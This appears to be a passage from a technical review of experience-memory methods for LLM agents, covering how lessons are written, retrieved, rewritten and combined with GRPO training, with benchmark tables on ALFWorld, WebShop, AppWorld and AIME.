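A successful episode shows that the whole sequence of actions worked, but not which actions mattered. This is still a problem if a designer responds to the judge's unreliability by storing lessons only from clear successes.

Suppose the agent succeeds in six of eight attempts at the tomato task and usually looks in the fridge first.

| Step | Successful attempts that include it | Failed attempts that include it |
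|---|---|---|
| Look in the fridge first | 6 of 6 | 2 of 2 |
| Go to the sink before cleaning | 6 of 6 | 0 of 2 |

A writer that reads only the six successes sees both steps every time and has no reason to prefer one. It might well store "Check the fridge, then go to the sink." The value of a step is the difference it makes,

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{step}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{no step}),$$

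whereas successes alone reveal only $P(\text{step} \mid \text{success})$, which is high for anything the agent habitually does. The two failures show that the sink separates the good attempts from the bad ones and the fridge does not. (To show that the fridge visit is useless, the writer would also need a success without it.)

Ouyang and colleagues measured how much failures add to memory on the shopping tasks, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. With ReasoningBank, the agent solved 87 of 187 tasks (46.5%) when entries came only from successes and 93 (49.7%) when they came from both successes and failures. The agent without memory solved 73, so most of the gain came from the successes. Adding failures raised Synapse's success rate only slightly, from 40.6% to 41.7%. It lowered Agent Workflow Memory's from 44.4% to 42.2%, presumably because that system turns failed attempts into workflows to follow rather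 than mistakes to avoid.

A successful episode can also contain an error. The agent in the tomato episode succeeded, so a judge with two labels would send the episode to the writer as a success, and the writer would look for reasons why it worked. The IBM system in *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (Fang, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) instead writes a *strategy tip* from a clean success, an *optimization tip* from a success that wasted effort, and a *recovery tip* from an error that the agent overcame. The tomato episode would produce a recovery tip, with a warning about the failed command and walking to the sink as the fix.

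Before writing the tip, a model traces the outcome back through the agent's reasoning to the decision that caused it. An agent that fails at step 15 may have made its mistake at step 3. The model separates the immediate cause, the recent decisions that allowed it, and the root cause. This diagnosis is one model's reading of one transcript, so false explanations can get into stored lessons.

With GPT-4.1 on AppWorld, the tips raised the share of new tasks solved from 69.6% to 73.2%. The share of scenarios in which the agent solved every variant of the task rose more, from 50.0% to 64.3%. Among the 21 scenarios in the hardest group, the number rose from 4 to 10. On the easiest of the tasks that the tips came from, the agent's score fell from 100% to 94.4%.

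### What comparing several attempts adds

ReasoningBank's basic version makes one attempt per task, so its successes and failures come from different tasks. If the agent tries the same task several times, the memory writer can compare the attempts more cleanly, because the goal and environment stay the same and only the actions differ.

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether comparing attempts helps by giving the agent five attempts at each shopping task. The writer read all five together, looked for what the good ones had in common and what went wrong in the others, and wrote at most five entries. To separate the benefit of comparing attempts from that of having more of them, they also ran a version in which the writer wrote entries from each attempt separately. In both versions, a model then picked the best of the five attempts as the agent's answer. The agent solved 55.1% of the tasks when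 the writer compared attempts and 52.4% when it didn't, a difference of five tasks. With five attempts but no memory, it solved 42.2%.

*Training-Free GRPO* carries the idea further. Cai, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization*, took GRPO's comparison of attempts and replaced the numerical advantage with a written one. The model's weights never change. For each problem:

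1. The model makes five attempts, with the current list of lessons in its prompt, and each attempt gets a reward.
2. If the attempts include both successes and failures, the model summarizes each one.
3. The model reads the summaries side by side, explains why some attempts did better, and writes a short lesson.
4. After a batch of problems, the model uses the new lessons to add, delete or modify entries in the list.

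Because of the second step, a group in which every attempt fails contributes nothing, as in GRPO itself.

The lessons came from 100 math problems, which the model worked through three times at a cost of about $18. The test was AIME, a hard high-school competition with 30 problems a year. DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, a large open model, took the test 32 times with a tool for running code, and the table shows the percentage of its answers that were correct.

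| Lessons in the prompt | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0 | 67.9 |
| Written by the model without attempting any problems | 79.8 | 67.3 |
| From one attempt per problem | 80.4 | 69.3 |
| From five attempts, without the correct answers | 80.7 | 68.9 |
| From five attempts, with the correct answers | 82.7 | 73.3 |

Advice the model made up without practice did not help. Lessons from single attempts improved results by about a point, as did comparing five attempts without knowing which were right. Most of the improvement came only when the model both compared attempts and had the correct answers. ReasoningBank's agent has no answers, so it may gain less from its lessons, although these results are from math problems and lessons may matter differently on a website.

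The evidence from web tasks is weaker. The full method raised DeepSeek's score on WebWalkerQA, a set of questions about the contents of websites, from 63.2% to 67.8%. The score of QwQ-32B, a weaker model, fell from 27.5% to 25.5% on a sample of 51 questions, a difference of one question. *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* suggests that the method needs a capable model. That may be true, but a one-question drop is little evidence for it.

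All five attempts in these experiments came from one model, so they may share a mistake. If every attempt tries to pay with the travel certificate, comparing the attempts can't show that the payment method is the problem. Zhu and colleagues designed *Execute-Distill-Verify* (EDV) for this case. Two different models each attempt a task twice. A third model, which made no attempts, compares the four attempts with the task's rules and proposes one to three lessons. The first two models then vote on each lesson separately, and the system saves it only if both approve.

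Three people inspected the stored lessons without knowing which method had produced them. The lessons came from retail tasks with at least one failed attempt, so the rates overstate how common traps are in general.

| Method | Lessons that endorse the agent's error (%) | Success on new tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | n/a | 76.4 |
| Agent reflects on one attempt | 22 | 76.5 |
| ReasoningBank, one attempt | 16 | 77.9 |
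| ReasoningBank, four attempts compared | 11 | 81.1 |
| EDV | 5 | 85.1 |

The last column averages three τ²-bench domains (airline, retail and telecom), with MiniMax-M2.1 as the agent. Plain reflection on single attempts didn't improve results on new tasks, while comparing four attempts added almost five points. The trap rates are harder to interpret because Zhu and colleagues don't report how many lessons they inspected.

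Voting raised the share of correct lessons from 80% of those proposed to 96.5% of those that passed both votes. It also discarded 18% of the correct lessons, because at least one reviewer rejected them. The vote improved performance only slightly. On retail tasks that the memory had already covered, EDV solved 88.6% with the vote and 87.1% without it. When a single model played every role, EDV reached at most 87.1%. No single component explains EDV's lead. Building its memory used 85% more tokens than plain reflection.

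### Who should write the entries

Having the agent write its own memory entries takes the least compute, and the agent's context already includes what it was trying to do. In Kim and colleagues' coding experiments, an agent gained more from its own memories than from another model's. But an agent that writes its own entries is also most likely to fall into the Self-Confirmation Trap.

A stronger teacher model doesn't reliably write better memory entries than the agent itself. In *From Player to Master*, Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) had several models write advice for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that was playing repeated games against the same opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, scored as rounds won minus rounds lost out of six, the player averaged 1.64 with advice from the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.21 with its own. In poker, the player did better with its own advice, losing 0.23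 chips per game compared with 0.78 with DeepSeek's. Wu and colleagues compared self-written and teacher-written entries in a different setting, where the agent was being trained and its weights changed as well.

The third option is to train the writer. Cai, Guo and colleagues trained *MemoPilot*, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, by reinforcement learning while keeping the player's weights fixed. After each game, MemoPilot reads the record of the game and its own previous notes, then writes new notes of at most 512 tokens. The notes contain a diagnosis of the opponent, a list of current hypotheses with how well each has held up, and instructions for the next game.

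The reward for a set of notes is the result of the next game only, because luck in later games would add noise. Training runs several copies of the same match in parallel and gives each set of notes an advantage equal to its reward minus the group's average at that point in the match. In poker, all the copies get the same cards, so notes don't gain an advantage from a lucky deal.

| Advice for the player | Rock-paper-scissors | Poker |
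|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | −1.36 |
| ReasoningBank, written by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.81 | −1.14 |
| Written by experienced human players | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| MemoPilot | 3.28 | 2.03 |

MemoPilot beat the human players even though they had read a description of the opponent's strategy. Its notes also helped Qwen3-235B, a much larger player that it had never trained with. This is the strongest evidence that a model can learn from results how to write useful entries.

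However, it comes from a favorable setting. Each opponent follows a fixed strategy, the advice can be tested almost at once in the next game, and Cai, Guo and colleagues trained a separate writer for each game. Notes on one opponent are closer to the notes Reflexion keeps between retries of the same task than to a lesson that must also work in a new kitchen. Household and web tasks rarely offer such a quick and fair test of an entry, although Complementary RL, a method for training agents with a memory, also trains its writer.

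### A good entry and a bad one

A model might write the following two entries from the tomato episode. They use ReasoningBank's three fields plus two more, a condition and a source, which Fang, Isahagian and colleagues store with every tip.

| | Good entry | Bad entry |
|---|---|---|
| **Title** | Stand at the sink before cleaning | Keep trying |
| **Description** | The clean command works only at a sink basin. | Persistence pays off when cleaning. |
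| **Content** | Take the object, go to the sink basin, then clean it. If you read "Nothing happens", check where you are before repeating the command. | If you read "Nothing happens", give the clean command again. It often works on the third try. |
| **When to apply** | The goal asks for a clean object. | Any command fails. |
| **Source** | One episode: failed twice at countertop 2, worked at once at the sink. | A successful episode. |

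The bad entry is dangerous because it agrees with the record. But it attributes the success to the repetition and omits the walk to the sink, so it turns the agent's mistake into advice. It also says "often" based on one episode, and its condition is so broad that it would apply to every task in which anything goes wrong.

A perfect judge wouldn't have prevented it, because the episode was a success, but a second attempt might have. If another agent repeats the command at the countertop until it runs out of steps, a writer that compares the two attempts can see that persistence doesn't explain why the first one succeeded.

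Zhu and colleagues tell their reviewers to reject entries by default and to throw out common sense, plain summaries of what happened, and anything that the task's rules already cover. An entry like "Clean objects carefully" would fail. Fang, Isahagian and colleagues make the same distinction with a shopping example, in which "make sure payment works" is useless but an instruction to call a named function and check that its result isn't empty is usable.

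"Keep trying" is specific and has apparent support in the transcript, so a careless reviewer could accept it. Neither ReasoningBank nor EDV tests a lesson by running the task again before saving it. Rerunning tasks would be slow and sometimes risky on a live website, but easy in a simulator like ALFWorld, where attempting a handful of cleaning tasks with and without the entry would probably show that this lesson is faulty.

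## Finding the right entry and applying it to a new task

A store soon holds more entries than an agent can usefully read, so the system must choose among them. Most systems find earlier tasks with descriptions similar to the new task's and put the entries from those tasks in the prompt. Some also rewrite the entries first. The agents below keep their weights fixed unless noted otherwise.

### Search by similarity

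An *embedding model* turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system embeds the task description behind each entry when it saves the entry. When a new task arrives, it embeds that description too and ranks the entries by cosine similarity:

$$\text{sim}(q, e) = \frac{q \cdot e}{\|q\|\,\|e\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom is the product of their lengths. Texts with closely related meanings score near 1 and unrelated texts score much lower.

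Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, and none has an obvious meaning. This made-up example uses three: the first roughly represents the object and its destination, the second cooling, and the third cleaning. The new goal, "put a cool tomato in diningtable", has the vector (3, 1, 0).

| Task the entry came from | Vector | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| put a clean tomato in diningtable | (3, 0, 1) | 0.900 |
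| put a cool mug in cabinet | (1, 2, 0) | 0.707 |
| put a clean apple in diningtable | (2, 0, 2) | 0.671 |
| put a clean cloth in bathtubbasin | (1, 0, 3) | 0.300 |

An agent given only the top entry would walk to the sink and miss the useful advice about the fridge, which ranks second. Retrieving two entries would fix this but add some irrelevant text. Many systems also set a minimum similarity. *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran SkillRL with a threshold of 0.4, which would remove the cloth entry here and keep the other three.

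In a real system, similarity was also a poor guide to whether retrieved advice would help. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory that IBM built for its agents. On AppWorld, the average similarity between a task and its retrieved advice was 0.463 for tasks where the agent did better with memory and 0.468 for tasks where it did worse.

Similarity search is better at producing a shortlist than at choosing the best entry. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval*, searched 623 stored trajectories from web, office and phone-app tasks. The top result contained a reusable procedure for 82.4% of new tasks, and at least one of the top five did for 97.8%. A language model that read short descriptions of the five chose a reusable trajectory 94.8% of the time. Agents solved 56.1% of tasks with the top search result, 62.3% with the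 model's choice, and 44.8% with a random choice from the five.

Kim and colleagues found the opposite in their coding experiments, where plain similarity search beat re-ranking by a model. The contents of the memory stores may explain the difference. Li, Wang and colleagues made each new task by altering one already in the store, so the store nearly always held a good match. Kim and colleagues removed every memory that came from the benchmark they were testing, so a re-ranker had far fewer close matches to choose from.

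### Learning which entries help

*MemRL* adds a record of past results to the search. Each stored experience has a number $Q$, its estimated usefulness. After an episode with reward $r$, between −1 and 1, the system updates every entry that was in the prompt:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$$

With a step size $\alpha$ of 0.2, an entry at 0.5 falls to 0.2 after one failure. For a new task, the system first shortlists entries above a similarity threshold, then ranks the shortlist by

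$$\text{score} = (1 - \lambda)\,\widehat{\text{sim}} + \lambda\,\widehat{Q}$$

The hats mean that the system has subtracted the shortlist's average from each quantity and divided by the shortlist's standard deviation, which puts both quantities on the same scale. If no entry passes the threshold, the agent works without memory.

Suppose the clean-tomato entry has recently failed on several cooling tasks, and $\lambda$ is 0.5.

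| Entry | Similarity | $Q$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean tomato | 0.900 | −0.2 | 0.09 |
| cool mug | 0.707 | 0.8 | 0.35 |
| clean apple | 0.671 | 0.3 | −0.44 |

The mug entry now ranks first. But the clean-tomato entry is excellent advice for cleaning tasks. If the agent usually retrieves it for those tasks, its $Q$ will be high and it will rank first again for this cooling task, because each entry has only one $Q$, which can't be high for cleaning and low for cooling.

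$Q$ also measures how often the agent succeeds with an entry in its prompt, not how much the entry helps. An entry that turns up mostly on easy tasks will look useful whatever its content. In *MemRL*, success rose from 21.5% among the entries with the lowest $Q$ to 88.1% among those with the highest, but easy tasks could explain part of the increase. If three entries are in the prompt, all three get the same update even if only one helped.

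*MemRL* proves that $Q$ settles around the true average reward. Each update multiplies the expected error by $1 - \alpha$, and after many updates the variance of $Q$ is at most $\alpha/(2 - \alpha)$ times that of the reward, or one ninth when $\alpha$ is 0.2. The proof assumes that neither the model nor the mix of tasks changes, so it doesn't cover an agent whose weights are still being trained.

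To test transfer, the designers froze the memory and ran the agent on new tasks. On ALFWorld, GPT-5-mini succeeded 83.6% of the time without memory, 95.0% with plain similarity search and 97.9% with learned usefulness ($Q$). The difference between the last two is about four games. Across four benchmarks, which used different models, the average success rates were 70.9%, 76.5% and 79.4%. Weighting similarity and $Q$ equally worked better than using either alone.

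One of the system's largest gains came from repeated attempts at the same questions, not from transfer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 35.7% without memory and 57.0% with it after ten passes through the questions. *MemRL* attributes this gain to memorized solutions, and an agent that reflected only on its own earlier attempts at each question did just as well.

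Memento makes the rating depend on the new task as well as the entry. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memento*, built an agent that answers questions by searching the web. GPT-4.1 plans the work and a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, carries it out. Each stored case holds a question, the plan, and whether the plan succeeded. A small neural network reads the new question and a stored case, and predicts $Q(s,c)$, the probability that the agent will succeed on question $s$ with case $c$ in the prompt. After each attempt, training reduces the loss

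$$L = -r \log Q(s,c) - (1 - r)\log\bigl(1 - Q(s,c)\bigr)$$

where $r$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the attempt succeeds, a prediction of 0.9 costs about 0.11 and a prediction of 0.1 costs about 2.3. The network could therefore learn to rate the same case highly for one question and poorly for another.

Using cases improved accuracy only slightly. After five rounds through about 3,200 questions, accuracy was 84.5% without cases, 84.9% with similarity search and 85.4% with the learned network. The learned network got about 19 more questions right than similarity search. Without cases, the agent's accuracy rose from 78.7% to 84.5% over the five rounds, so most of the improvement didn't depend on case memory.

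Learned retrieval is a reasonable addition to similarity search when an agent sees many similar tasks and gets reliable rewards, but it's probably not worth building first.

### How many entries to send

In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues varied the number of retrieved cases and scored answers by their word overlap with the correct ones. The score was 59.9 with no cases, 63.6 with one, 64.5 with four and 63.9 with 32. One case brought most of the gain, and using more than four took more computation without raising the score further. *MemRL* also did best with a few entries, scoring higher with three than with one or five on a set of computer-science questions.

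Jayaram and colleagues found that the best amount of guidance also varies by model. Each model attempted AppWorld's training and development tasks and wrote one to three lessons per trajectory. It then merged near-duplicate lessons into *guidelines*. A guideline's *support* is the number of lessons behind it. At test time, the agent received either all its guidelines or a smaller set. gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, did best with about 29 guidelines: a core with support of at least three, plus those whose source tasks most resembled the current one.

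The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with the number of guidelines in brackets.

| Model | No memory | All guidelines | Best smaller set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 95.2 (207) | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.5 | not run | 94.6 (12) |
| GLM-5 | 87.5 | 87.5 (72) | not reported |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 | 89.3 (191) | 85.7 (47) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 63.4 | 64.6 (87) | not reported |
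| gpt-oss-120b | 39.9 | 51.2 (199) | 55.4 (about 29) |

DeepSeek's score rose each time it got more guidelines, from 12 to 19 to 47 to 191. Of the 191, 144 came from a single lesson. When Jayaram and colleagues asked for a short list of the most relevant guidelines instead, they got twelve that read well but raised the score by only 2.9 points, compared with 9.5 for the full set. For gpt-oss-120b, the smaller set was better by about seven tasks out of 168. It also used fewer tokens per task than the full set (116,000 compared with 166,000), and only slightly more than the 110,000 used with no memory.

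The evidence for giving weaker models less is still thin. Two runs of the same DeepSeek configuration gave different outcomes on about 32 tasks, although the total barely changed, and Jayaram and colleagues treat gaps of under five tasks as noise. They also compared the smaller sets on the test tasks, which favors whichever set happened to do best. Gemma, the other weak model, gained almost nothing from the full set and did worse with a very small one, so the evidence comes mainly from gpt-oss-120b. It is safer for a designer to test several amounts on each model.

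Memory also helped most on tasks that a model could nearly do. On tasks of medium difficulty, DeepSeek's score rose from 81.2% to 97.9% with memory. On the hardest tasks, gpt-oss-120b solved every variant of a scenario 4.8% of the time without memory and 9.5% with it.

### When the agent should read its memory

A system can insert entries once at the start of an episode, insert newly retrieved ones at every step, or wait for the agent to ask. Zhao and colleagues compared these schedules without changing the content of the memories. They used four existing memory systems, including ReasoningBank and SkillRL, and seven models on household, shopping and question-answering tasks. When the agent decides, the prompt mentions that past experience is available. If the agent writes a retrieval marker in its reasoning, the system searches the memory using the current context and adds the results before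 the agent acts.

Letting the agent ask for memory entries generally worked best. This was also true when Zhao and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on ALFWorld under each schedule. The model that could ask scored 5.3 points higher than the one that read entries at the start and 8.0 points higher than the one that read them at every step.

Agents requested memory entries mostly at the first step, and again when repeated searches for an object had failed. Stronger models made fewer requests. With ReasoningBank on ALFWorld, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model made 2.17 requests per game on average, DeepSeek-V4-Pro made 0.82 and GPT-5.2 made none. GPT-5.2 made none on the shopping or question-answering tasks either, so for that model the schedule amounted to having no memory. Any advantage it had there can't come from reading entries at better moments.

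To check whether timing matters, Zhao and colleagues ran two altered versions. In one, the agent asked for entries but received none. In the other, the system inserted entries at random steps, about as often as the agent would have asked. These are the success rates on ALFWorld with ReasoningBank, in percent.

| Version | Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Agent asks and gets entries | 73.4 | 91.8 |
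| Agent asks and gets nothing | 71.6 | 86.6 |
| Entries at random steps | 68.5 | 84.3 |

Giving the agent entries at random steps was worse than giving it none, which suggests that badly timed advice distracts it. The entries themselves added 5.2 points for DeepSeek but only 1.8 for Qwen, or about two games out of 134. An agent that asks for entries must also notice when it needs help, and Zhao and colleagues warn that small models may not do this reliably from a prompt alone.

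### Rewriting an entry for the current task

Even the right entry can contain details that no longer apply, such as an old file name or date. *Query-conditioned reuse*, which Li, Wang and colleagues propose, adds a step between finding a trajectory and acting on it. A model reads the trajectory, the new goal and the opening observation, and writes a short note with four parts. For the cool tomato, a note based on the mug episode might read:

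- **Procedure:** Find the object, take it to the fridge, cool it, then carry it to the target.
- **Look up again:** Where the tomato is, and which fridge this kitchen has.
- **Use only if:** The goal asks for a cool object.
- **Check:** The cooling command worked before you put the object down.

To test this, they made 2,391 new tasks from the 623 successful trajectories, up to four from each, mostly by keeping the procedure and changing details such as people, files, dates or the starting state. DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted each task with the same chosen trajectory presented in different forms. A model wrote the summary in the table before seeing the new task, with the same length limit as the note.

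| What the agent received | Success (%) | Tokens per task | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.4 | 15,200 | 24.6 |
| Summary | 47.9 | 8,100 | 20.8 |
| Full trajectory | 51.6 | 18,400 | 21.9 |
| Query-conditioned note | 62.3 | 9,400 | 16.7 |

The note took 48.9% fewer tokens than the full trajectory, even counting the tokens used to write it. The summary was just as short, so brevity alone doesn't explain the higher success rate.

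The note's advantage over the full trajectory came mainly from tasks whose details had changed. When the new task had the same details as the old one, the full trajectory added 26.9 points over no memory and the note added 29.6. When at least four details had changed, or both the main object and the starting state had, the full trajectory added 2.2 points and the note added 20.1. In those cases, agents with the full trajectory reused an outdated value on 46.9% of tasks, compared with 10.9% for agents with the note.

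This test favors the note because the new tasks change the details but keep the old procedure, which is the situation the note is for. Tasks that recur in ordinary work may also need a different procedure. The test left out failed trajectories and notes that combine several memories.

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *MemHarness*, have the agent do its own rewriting, and they train it with GRPO, so its weights are not fixed. Each entry includes the observation the agent had when the lesson arose. The agent compares that observation with the current one, then either writes guidance for the present situation or sets the memory aside, in which case the prompt tells it to rely on its own reasoning. With a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, they measured these success rates on ALFWorld:

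| Version at test time | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Trained agent rewrites entries | 85.2 |
| No memory | 83.0 |
| Entries inserted unchanged | 79.6 |
| Untrained model rewrites entries | 77.7 |

This agent did worse with unchanged entries than with no entries. Because it had trained on rewritten entries, that isn't a fair measure of unchanged entries in general. The untrained model's result is more informative because it suggests that asking just any model to rewrite an entry is not enough.

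The agent can reject a memory it retrieves, but it often fails to do so when the memory doesn't apply. It rejected 8.7% of retrieved memories on ALFWorld and 56.0% on WebShop. To test its judgment, Wu, Fu and colleagues had a strong model make small edits to 1,000 situations so that the retrieved memory no longer applied. On ALFWorld, the rejection rate rose only from 0.6% to 6.4%, and the agent passed along 37.3% of the memories unchanged. On WebShop, where the agent already rejected most memories, the rate rose from 72.1% to 78.8%.

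A program can make some repairs to stored trajectories without using a model. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that trajectories with outdated commands can be worse than no memory, and their repair method, MATE, uses such a program. It deletes old instructions to the agent and extracts each command with the observations before and after it. It updates a command to the current form only if the command exactly matches a known old form. Finally, it trims the result to a token limit.

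With the full MATE method, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 81.3%, compared with 72.4% without memory. It scored 51.5% when the command substitution was left out and 73.1% when old instructions were not deleted. A 72-billion-parameter model scored 87.3% without memory, 69.4% with the raw trajectories and 93.3% with MATE. The improvement over no memory is statistically reliable only for the larger model. With newly collected trajectories, which already used the current commands, the smaller model scored 76.9% with MATE, 3 points less than with the unmodified trajectories. MATE is useful after an interface changes, if somebody can list what changed.

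### Memory in products

IBM's memory is part of an open-source library, altk-evolve, and IBM uses it in two products. Jayaram and colleagues at IBM say the library can save each guideline with its category, reason, trigger, source task and support. By default, an agent receives only a core of high-support guidelines plus those from similar tasks, because a weak model with too much memory performs worse without showing an error.

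In CUGA, IBM's multi-agent assistant, the parts that analyze the task, choose software functions and split the work into steps each receive their own advice. A first evaluation on 50 tasks found no significant effect. The team later discovered that a bug had kept the system from saving anything new to memory. After the repair, GPT-4.1's score on AppWorld rose from 71.0% to 72.4%, which is within the noise. GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model, rose from 87.8% to 93.2% with all 164 of its guidelines, but used 36% more tokens. With a subset of 29 guidelines, it scored 88.4%.

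The other product, watsonx Orchestrate, is a platform for building workplace assistants. One assistant tried to submit an expense claim with a receipt in an unsupported image format, and had to convert the receipt and submit again. When a different employee's claim later came with another kind of image file, the assistant retrieved a guideline from the first case, converted the receipt to PDF and submitted once. This is only one example, but duplicate submissions can cost a company money.

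A guideline with a high support count can still be bad advice. One popular guideline in the AppWorld tests told agents to keep loading pages of results until a page came back with fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20 when the default was 5, so it stopped after the first page and failed a task it had solved without memory. The team rewrote the guideline by hand to tell agents to set the limit explicitly and continue until a page came back empty. IBM's pipeline has no automatic way to mark a guideline as wrong or outdated, and Jayaram and colleagues say they would not run it unattended without one.

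Anthropic's "dreaming" feature, a research preview in August 2026, tidies the stored memory of the company's managed agents. According to Jayaram and colleagues, who read its documentation, it settles contradictions in favor of the most recent value and removes stale entries. They found no sign that it counts how many experiences support an entry. IBM's system, by contrast, keeps that count but ignores how recent a guideline is.

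## Training the policy while it reads from the memory

Most of the agents in the previous sections kept their weights fixed. When the weights change, the memory has to change too, because each entry describes how the agent behaved when it produced the trajectory, and that behavior shifts with every weight update. A weak model also produces few successes to learn from at the start, and it may not be able to use the memory's advice.

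### The loop in EvolveR

Wu and colleagues alternate between writing and acting. (They published EvolveR at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026 as *From Interactions to Principles*.) One round has four steps:

1. With its weights frozen, the model reads each finished trajectory and writes one principle. A success produces a strategy to follow, and a failure produces a warning.
2. The system removes duplicates. Eight attempts at one question tend to produce similar principles, so the model compares the new ones in pairs and keeps one of each kind. If an older principle has a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 and the model judges that the two mean the same, the system attaches the new trajectory to the older principle.
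3. The agent answers new questions. At each step it can search the memory, search an external collection of documents, or give its answer. A memory search returns three principles.
4. GRPO updates the weights from eight attempts at each of 128 questions, and the updated model writes the next round of principles.

GRPO can train searching the memory because searching is an action. If the attempts that searched did better than the other attempts at the same question, searching becomes more likely. This comparison is impossible when a system puts the same entries in the prompts for all eight attempts.

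The reward muddies the comparison, though. It is a weighted sum,

$$R(\tau) = w_o R_{\text{outcome}}(\tau) + w_f R_{\text{format}}(\tau)$$

where $R_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 for an exactly correct answer and 0 otherwise. The format part pays for a balanced number of reasoning steps and for searching the memory and the documents. It is zero unless the trajectory contains reasoning, a search and an answer. If all eight attempts are wrong, the ones with better form still get a positive advantage, so the weights change even though no attempt was right. An EvolveR agent may therefore search its memory often because searching pays, and not because the principles help.

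With a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, EvolveR averaged 0.382 on the seven question-answering sets, where 1 means every answer is exactly right, compared with 0.325 for the best baseline, a version of Search-R1. The gains were largest on sets whose questions combine several facts, such as 2WikiMultiHopQA (0.381 compared with 0.319). Another version of Search-R1 was ahead by 0.003 on TriviaQA and 0.001 on PopQA. On Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions, EvolveR answered one more question correctly than a prompting-only method.

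The higher average may not be due to the memory alone. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about 700 worked examples from Natural Questions and HotpotQA before reinforcement learning, and they don't report a run of plain GRPO from the same starting point.

EvolveR also did badly on ALFWorld when Xia and colleagues compared it with their own competing method. With a seven-billion-parameter model, it scored 43.8%, against the 77.6% they list for plain GRPO. On the question-answering sets, it kept its lead over Search-R1 in their table (43.1% compared with 38.5%). Researchers rarely tune a competitor's method as carefully as their own, so the ALFWorld result is weak evidence against EvolveR.

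Wu and colleagues also tested who should write the principles during training. In one version the agent wrote them, and in the other GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, did. These are the average scores on the seven sets:

| Size of the agent's model | Agent writes | GPT-4o-mini writes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 0.150 | 0.220 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.270 | 0.290 |
| 3 billion | 0.382 | 0.370 |

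Wu and colleagues conclude that a more capable model benefits more from its own principles because they suit the way it reasons. That would fit the coding experiments in which agents gained most from memories they had written themselves. But the difference is clear only for the smallest model, which did better with the teacher's principles on all seven question sets. At 1.5 billion parameters, most of the gap comes from 14 Bamboogle questions. At 3 billion, the lead for the agent's own principles comes almost entirely from PopQA, and without that set the averages are 0.373 and 0.371. The safest conclusion is that a very small model needs a teacher and a slightly larger one may not.

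### SkillRL: a strong teacher, then GRPO

In SkillRL, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 writes the memory. A base model first attempts the tasks, and o3 reads both its successes and its failures. From a failure, o3 extracts where the attempt went wrong, the faulty action, the right action, and a general principle.

The resulting library contains general skills and skills that each apply to one type of task. One general skill, "Pre-Action Sanity Check", is to confirm that a command's requirements are met before giving it, a broader version of the sink entry. A skill specific to tasks that involve placing two objects is to make sure the first is in place before looking for the second.

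The next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce complete solutions written by the teacher. These solutions apply the skills and spell out the reasoning. There are 7,500 for ALFWorld and 2,400 for WebShop. Xia and colleagues include this step because a model that has never practiced with skills gains little from them. The fine-tuned model also becomes the reference model in GRPO's penalty, which discourages the agent from drifting away from the way o3 used the skills.

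The system then trains the policy with GRPO, measuring success on a validation set every five steps. If success on a task type is below 40%, o3 reads up to ten failed attempts and writes at most three new skills. The library grew from 55 skills to 100 during training, mostly in task-specific skills. One experiment took about 30 hours on eight high-end graphics processors.

With the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, SkillRL's 12.3-point gain over plain GRPO on ALFWorld varied widely by task type. Success rose from 72.5% to 95.5% on cooling tasks and from 64.7% to 87.5% on tasks with two objects, but only from 89.3% to 90.0% on cleaning tasks.

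### How much the skills contribute

Xia and colleagues tested their system by removing one part at a time, and the results don't support their claim that the 12.3-point gain is "directly attributable to our skill-augmentation mechanism". The table gives success rates in percent.

| Version | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Complete SkillRL | 89.9 | 72.7 |
| Library fixed after the start | 84.4 | 70.3 |
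| Task-specific skills only | 76.8 | 61.4 |
| No fine-tuning on o3's solutions | 65.2 | 46.5 |
| Raw trajectories instead of skills | 61.7 | 50.2 |
| Plain GRPO, no memory | 77.6 | 66.1 |

Without the fine-tuning, an agent with skills scored lower than an agent trained with GRPO alone, by 12.4 points on ALFWorld and 19.6 on WebShop. The GRPO-only agent never saw o3's solutions. Xia and colleagues also took its scores from an earlier paper, so the training set-up may differ in other ways. They don't report a run that fine-tunes a model on o3's solutions and then trains it with GRPO and an empty memory, which they would need to isolate the effect of the skills.

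Two results from other teams suggest that the same seven-billion-parameter model can reach SkillRL's level without skills. Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, fine-tuned it on solutions from ALFWorld's scripted expert, a program that plays the game by fixed rules. With no reinforcement learning and no memory, it succeeded on 94.1% of the test games in unfamiliar rooms. The second result uses GiGPO, a refinement of GRPO that also compares individual steps that different attempts took from the same situation. *RetroAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GiGPO scored 90.8% on ALFWorld and 72.8% on WebShop, again with no memory. The set-ups differ, so these numbers don't rank the methods exactly.

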